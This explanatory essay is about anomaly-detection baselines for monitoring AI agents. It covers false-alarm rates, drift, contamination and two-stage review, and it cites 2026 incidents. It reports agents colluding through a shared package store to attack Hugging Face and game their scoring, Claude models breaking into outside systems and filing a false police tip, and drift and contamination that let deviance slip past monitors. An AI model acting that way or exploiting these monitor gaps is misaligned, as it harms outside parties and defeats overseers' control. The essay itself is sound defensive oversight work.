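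Whether 28 hours per deviant run is too much depends on what the run did. At $60 an hour, it costs about $1,700, which is cheap if the agent broke into another company but far too much if it only took a redundant step. Reviewers may also become careless after a hundred non-deviant runs in a row, which would lower the detection rate even if the monitor stayed the same.

One way to make alarms worth more without improving the score is to narrow what the system covers, as a Stanford lecture on intrusion detection recommends. Suppose only 50,000 of the million runs have access to outside servers, and these contain all 100 deviant runs. The base rate among them is 1 in 500, so the monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate now raises 589 alarms, of which 15% are real, and reviewing them takes 147 hours. But nobody is watching the other 950,000 runs, which may contain a kind of deviance the overseer didn't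 think of.

An overseer can also wait for more evidence before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* studies such policies for computer networks, where hackers make up a small share of users and acting on every signal is costly. Suppose 1 in 10,000 deployments of an agent is persistently deviant. One alarm would make deviance 0.9% likely, and a second alarm on the next run would raise that to 45% if the alarms were independent. But alarms are seldom independent. An acceptable agent with an odd task will keep setting off the monitor for the same reason. Waiting also gives a deviant agent more time to do harm.

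False alarms with a common cause are easier to clear. Erbacher (2022) argues in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that they deserve the same depth of analysis as real detections. If 4,000 of the 9,999 false alarms came from one new documentation site, a reviewer could read a few of those runs and approve the site, saving up to 1,000 hours. But approving the site would also clear any deviant run that used it.

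### Unusual is not the same as harmful

All these figures assume particular detection and false-alarm rates. A baseline's false-alarm rate depends largely on how often acceptable behavior is new, which a more accurate baseline can't change much.

Suppose every deviant run contacts an address for the first time, and so do 3% of acceptable runs. A monitor that flags first contacts catches every deviant run, but if 1 run in 10,000 is deviant, it raises about 300 false alarms for each real one. Raising the threshold won't separate the two groups if the baseline assigns all new addresses the same score.

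Sommer and Paxson (2010) described this problem for computer networks in *Outside the Closed World*. They noted that security teams rarely used machine learning to detect intrusions in real networks, despite extensive research. Their main claim was that finding attacks is fundamentally different from the tasks machine learning does well. They list difficulties including the serious consequences of errors, the diversity of normal traffic, and the "semantic gap" between reporting that something is abnormal and telling an operator what it means.

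Agents have all three problems. The semantic gap may be somewhat narrower for them because the log of a run includes the user's request. A reader can often tell from the request why the agent did something new, but a score based on tool names doesn't include that information.

Much acceptable novelty also arrives all at once, for example when an agent gets a new task or new tools. When the coding agent moved to a project with remote tests, 93% of its runs set off the alarm. One detector's false-alarm rate rose from 4.5% to 74% when Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of familiar tools.

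A new version of the model behind the agent can have the same effect with no change in tasks or tools. Suppose an upgrade makes the coding agent consult online documentation twice as often, so that external calls rise from 1% to 2% of its steps. In runs of 320 steps, an alarm set at 11 external calls would have flagged about 460 of every million normal runs before the upgrade, and would flag about 59,000 after it. The new behavior is harmless, and a careful user might even prefer it.

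### Refreshing the baseline

An overseer can get rid of these alarms by rebuilding the baseline from recent runs. After an upgrade this takes a while, because the new version first has to produce enough runs and somebody has to check that they are acceptable. Until then the overseer must either put up with the false alarms or raise the threshold and catch fewer deviant runs.

Worse, refreshing can build an agent's gradual deviance into the baseline. Suppose external calls rise by a tenth each week because the agent is sending out more and more of the company's data, and the overseer rebuilds the baseline every week from the week before. After 17 weeks, external calls have gone from 1% to 5% of steps. A run of 320 steps then averages 16.2 external calls, while the refreshed baseline predicts 14.7. With a standard deviation of 3.9, that difference is too small to detect in any single run. The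 original alarm at 11 calls would by then flag about 93% of runs.

The overseer can keep the original baseline and compare each run with both it and the recent one. When a run is normal under the recent baseline but unusual under the original, something has changed since the original was built, and a person can decide whether the change is acceptable. The original baseline also produces more false alarms as legitimate changes accumulate.

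Slow changes are easier to detect in totals over many runs. If the agent completes 1,000 runs a week, its external calls rise from about 3,200 to about 3,520 in the first week of the drift. This increase is nearly four standard deviations if the steps are independent. They aren't quite independent, because tasks differ from week to week, so the real margin is smaller. The overseer could therefore notice the drift at the first refresh by comparing the new baseline with the one it replaces. This comparison takes almost no work and requires one human decision per refresh rather than one per run.

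### When deviance is already in the baseline

Deviance can get into a baseline through slow drift, or it may have been there from the start. If the coding agent rewrote failing tests in 30% of the runs used to build the baseline, rewriting a test has a surprise of only 1.2 nats, about the same as a search.

Even a small share of deviant runs can do damage if the baseline is a good model. Let $c$ be the share of deviant runs in the data, $P$ the distribution of normal trajectories and $P_{\text{dev}}$ the distribution of deviant ones. A model that fits the data well gives a trajectory $h$ the probability

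$$Q(h) = (1-c)\,P(h) + c\,P_{\text{dev}}(h) \ \geq\ c\,P_{\text{dev}}(h).$$

It follows that

$$\ln \frac{P_{\text{dev}}(h)}{Q(h)} \ \leq\ \ln \frac{1}{c}.$$

The left side is the evidence that a run comes from this kind of deviance rather than from the baseline. If 1% of the data is deviant, this evidence can't exceed 4.6 nats, however long the run is. Cohen and colleagues' bound for imitations that allow for a switch in behavior has the same form, with the weight of the switching programs in place of $c$.

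A rougher baseline is less affected by contamination. Suppose 1% of the past runs came from the deviant coding agent, which makes external calls in 5% of its steps. A baseline that only averages the frequency of each action then puts the rate of external calls at 1.04% instead of 1%. At that rate, 320 steps would contain about 3.3 external calls, so a deviant run with 16 still stands out. The baseline is too crude to represent the deviant runs as a separate kind. Averaging gives no such protection against a habit found in most of the data.

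Checking the baseline runs by hand is the obvious remedy, and it works best against common deviance. A random sample of 299 runs has a 95% chance of including at least one run with a habit that occurs in 1% of them. The reviewer still has to recognize the habit as objectionable, which may be hard if every run they have seen contains it.

Contamination can also be sudden if the overseer compares an agent with other agents running at the same time. METR, which evaluates AI systems, helped investigate a July 2026 incident in which this might have mattered. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises, each supposedly isolated from the others. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. Some of these agents noticed traces of others in a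 shared store of software packages and turned it into a message board.

About 1,200 agents used the board during the period under investigation and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. By the afternoon of July 11, the vast majority of the agents then active on it, roughly 700, were taking part in an attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the exercises were scored.

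These counts suggest how a baseline built from an agent's peers could miss deviance that the peers share. This is an inference, since the investigation covered the agents' behavior, not baselines. The table assumes that OpenAI launched 30,000 agents and, in the last row, that the overseer assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to anything that has never happened.

| Comparison group | Share that joined the attack | Surprise of joining |
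|---|---|---|
| All agents launched | 2.3% | 3.8 nats |
| Agents that used the message board | 58% | 0.5 nats |
| Earlier runs without any such attack | 0% | 9.2 nats |

Compared with the other agents on the board, an agent that stayed out of the attack is slightly more surprising than one that joined. An overseer might unintentionally create a similar comparison group by using a separate baseline for each kind of task, which usually reduces false alarms. Here, agents with impossible tasks were especially likely to look for ways to cheat, and some with the same task formed teams, so a baseline of peers with the same task could have included a lot of the misconduct it was meant to help detect.

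In the first few hours, only about 50 agents had joined the board, or 0.17% of the assumed 30,000, so using it would have had a surprise of 6.4 nats. A peer baseline that kept updating would have become less sensitive as more agents joined. Earlier runs are a safer comparison, provided that the agents in them were not already doing the same thing.

### How developers found misbehavior in 2026

Developers have published some accounts of how they discovered their agents' misbehavior, and discovery took anywhere from minutes to months. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes Claude models running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, accessing data that required a fee or an access token, and using link shorteners to get around a tool's limits. Anthropic judges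 that these cases had minimal impact.

In the best-documented case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was taking a test that required it to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On July 18, it came to a police web page about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and submitted a made-up account of having seen someone near the scene. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on September 28, 72 days later.

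Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them the following week. They then found that their system had treated it as spam. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that they called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic has switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

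A baseline might well have missed this tip. Bot Mutiny reports that the model's instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. Filling in a form is probably ordinary in a test that consists of trying things out on web pages. If so, nothing would look odd in a log of tool names. Including addresses in the log would add only another new website, and every website in the test is new. The tip was harmful because of its text, which claimed a sighting that never happened.

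In a separate assessment, Anthropic describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The exercises were supposed to be cut off from the internet, but a configuration error left them connected. Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents on July 30. It didn't identify the fourth, which dated from January, until August.

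Anthropic then tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, caught the behavior reliably. The classifiers that check autonomous actions in its coding product would have blocked two of the three main incidents. New monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact caught every incident except the one involving Claude Mythos 5. In that case, the monitor concluded from the model's reasoning that the whole environment was a simulation. These tests used only a handful of known incidents, so they provide little evidence about other kinds of deviance or how often the monitors would interrupt acceptable work.

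An agent's explanations don't affect a baseline that sees only its actions. Such a baseline might have flagged the Mythos 5 incident, in which the model registered an account on a public software repository and uploaded a malicious package. In earlier exercises that really were isolated, contact with a public server should have been close to impossible, so the first successful connection would have received a very high anomaly score. This is speculation, and the same alarm would have gone off for harmless runs in the misconfigured environment. Those false alarms would still have been useful because they would have revealed the configuration error.

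OpenAI's fastest published response was much quicker. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to an OpenAI report on an agent that reached an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged the behavior within 15 minutes, a person began to review it three minutes later, and the run ended 2.5 hours after that. If the agent took an action every ten seconds, it could take about 900 more while people decided what to do, so a faster alarm would have made hardly any difference. One case doesn't show how long OpenAI usually takes, and companies have more reason to publish quick catches than slow ones.

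Outside reviewers have seen little evidence of how well such monitoring works. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk is low, but mainly because the models' capabilities are limited rather than because of safeguards such as monitoring. Examples that Anthropic had left out of its public report made them think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review, written for METR, was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, so it isn't an independent measurement of detection or false-alarm rates.

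Coverage is a separate problem from accuracy, since a monitor that isn't running raises no alarms and can give the impression that all is well. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company has extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents, which implies that some use is still not monitored. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report, mentions that a classifier for chemical and biological risks had an eleven-month gap that Anthropic didn't notice at the time.

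In these accounts, Anthropic describes searches for specific signs, trained classifiers and language models that read transcripts. None of these is a behavioral baseline in the sense used here. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) likewise lists automated offline monitoring, classifiers that block actions, sandboxes and reviews of code changes. For OpenAI, the published times don't show what kind of score raised the alarm. So these incidents show what a baseline would have to deal with, but they give no evidence of how well one performs in deployment.

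### A cheap first look and a careful second one

Unlike a baseline, a careful reader of transcripts can judge whether a departure is harmful, but reading every run takes a lot of work. So it makes sense to have a less demanding monitor select which runs the reader gets. The reader can be a language model, a person, or a model that passes its alarms to a person.

Anthropic used this arrangement when it widened its search for break-ins to about 481 million transcripts. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude then read those. A person spending 15 minutes on each would have needed more than 1,200 working years, so the second stage had to be automatic too. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity.

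The incidents consisted of seven runs, about one for every 70 million transcripts. At that rate, no plausible baseline would produce alarms worth sending straight to a person. A baseline could still serve as the low-compute filtering stage, which only has to reduce the number of transcripts left to review without losing the runs that matter.

As with investigations triggered by surprise, the first stage limits what the second can find:

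$$\text{overall detection} = \text{first-stage detection} \times \text{share of those runs that the reader recognizes}.$$

The table returns to a million runs with 100 deviant ones and uses invented rates for a baseline at four thresholds.

| First-stage detection | First-stage false alarms | Runs for the reader | Deviant runs found by a reader who recognizes 90% | Deviant runs found by a perfect reader |
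|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5% | 5,050 | 45 | 50 |
| 80% | 2% | 20,078 | 72 | 80 |
| 95% | 10% | 100,085 | 86 | 95 |
| 99% | 30% | 300,069 | 89 | 99 |

With the threshold in the top row, replacing a good reader with a perfect one finds five more deviant runs. Keeping the good reader and lowering the threshold to the third row finds about 41 more, but gives the reader 20 times as much to read. An overseer with a cheap automatic reader should therefore set the first threshold far lower than they would for alarms that go to people. Even a false-alarm rate of 10%, which would be useless for human review, cuts the automatic reader's reading by 90% compared with reading every run.

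The two stages may also miss some of the same runs. If the baseline catches 80% of deviant runs and the reader would recognize 90% of all deviant runs, the pair catches between 70% and 80%. The total is 80% if the baseline also misses every run the reader would miss, and 70% if the baseline catches all of those runs.

The two stages' false alarms also overlap, which lowers the share of final alarms that are real. Runs that look odd to a baseline may also be hard for a reader to judge. Suppose a reader wrongly flags 0.2% of ordinary acceptable runs. At the second threshold in the table, the same rate would give about 40 false alarms beside 72 real ones, so 64% of the final alarms would be real. If the reader instead wrongly flags 1% of the odd runs it receives, there are 200 false alarms, and only 26% of the final alarms are real. The reader's false-alarm rate therefore has to be measured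 on runs that the first stage has flagged, because a rate measured on ordinary runs will be too low.

Anthropic's first review, for example, missed the January incident at the first stage, when an AI agent looked for transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access. About 141,000 transcripts went on to the scan, but the agent had missed a set in which Claude also had access, including the January run. Even a careful reading of the 141,000 could therefore not have found the incident. Anthropic found it only because it noticed the missing set while assembling transcripts to share with METR.

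An overseer can look for first-stage misses by sending the reader a random sample of runs that the baseline didn't flag. This works poorly for rare deviance. At the second threshold, 20 deviant runs remain among about 980,000 unflagged ones, and a sample of 10,000 has an 18% chance of including any of them. But a bad habit that occurs in 1% of unflagged runs would appear about 100 times in the same sample. Sampling is therefore most useful for finding deviance that is common enough to look normal, which is the kind a baseline is worst at detecting.
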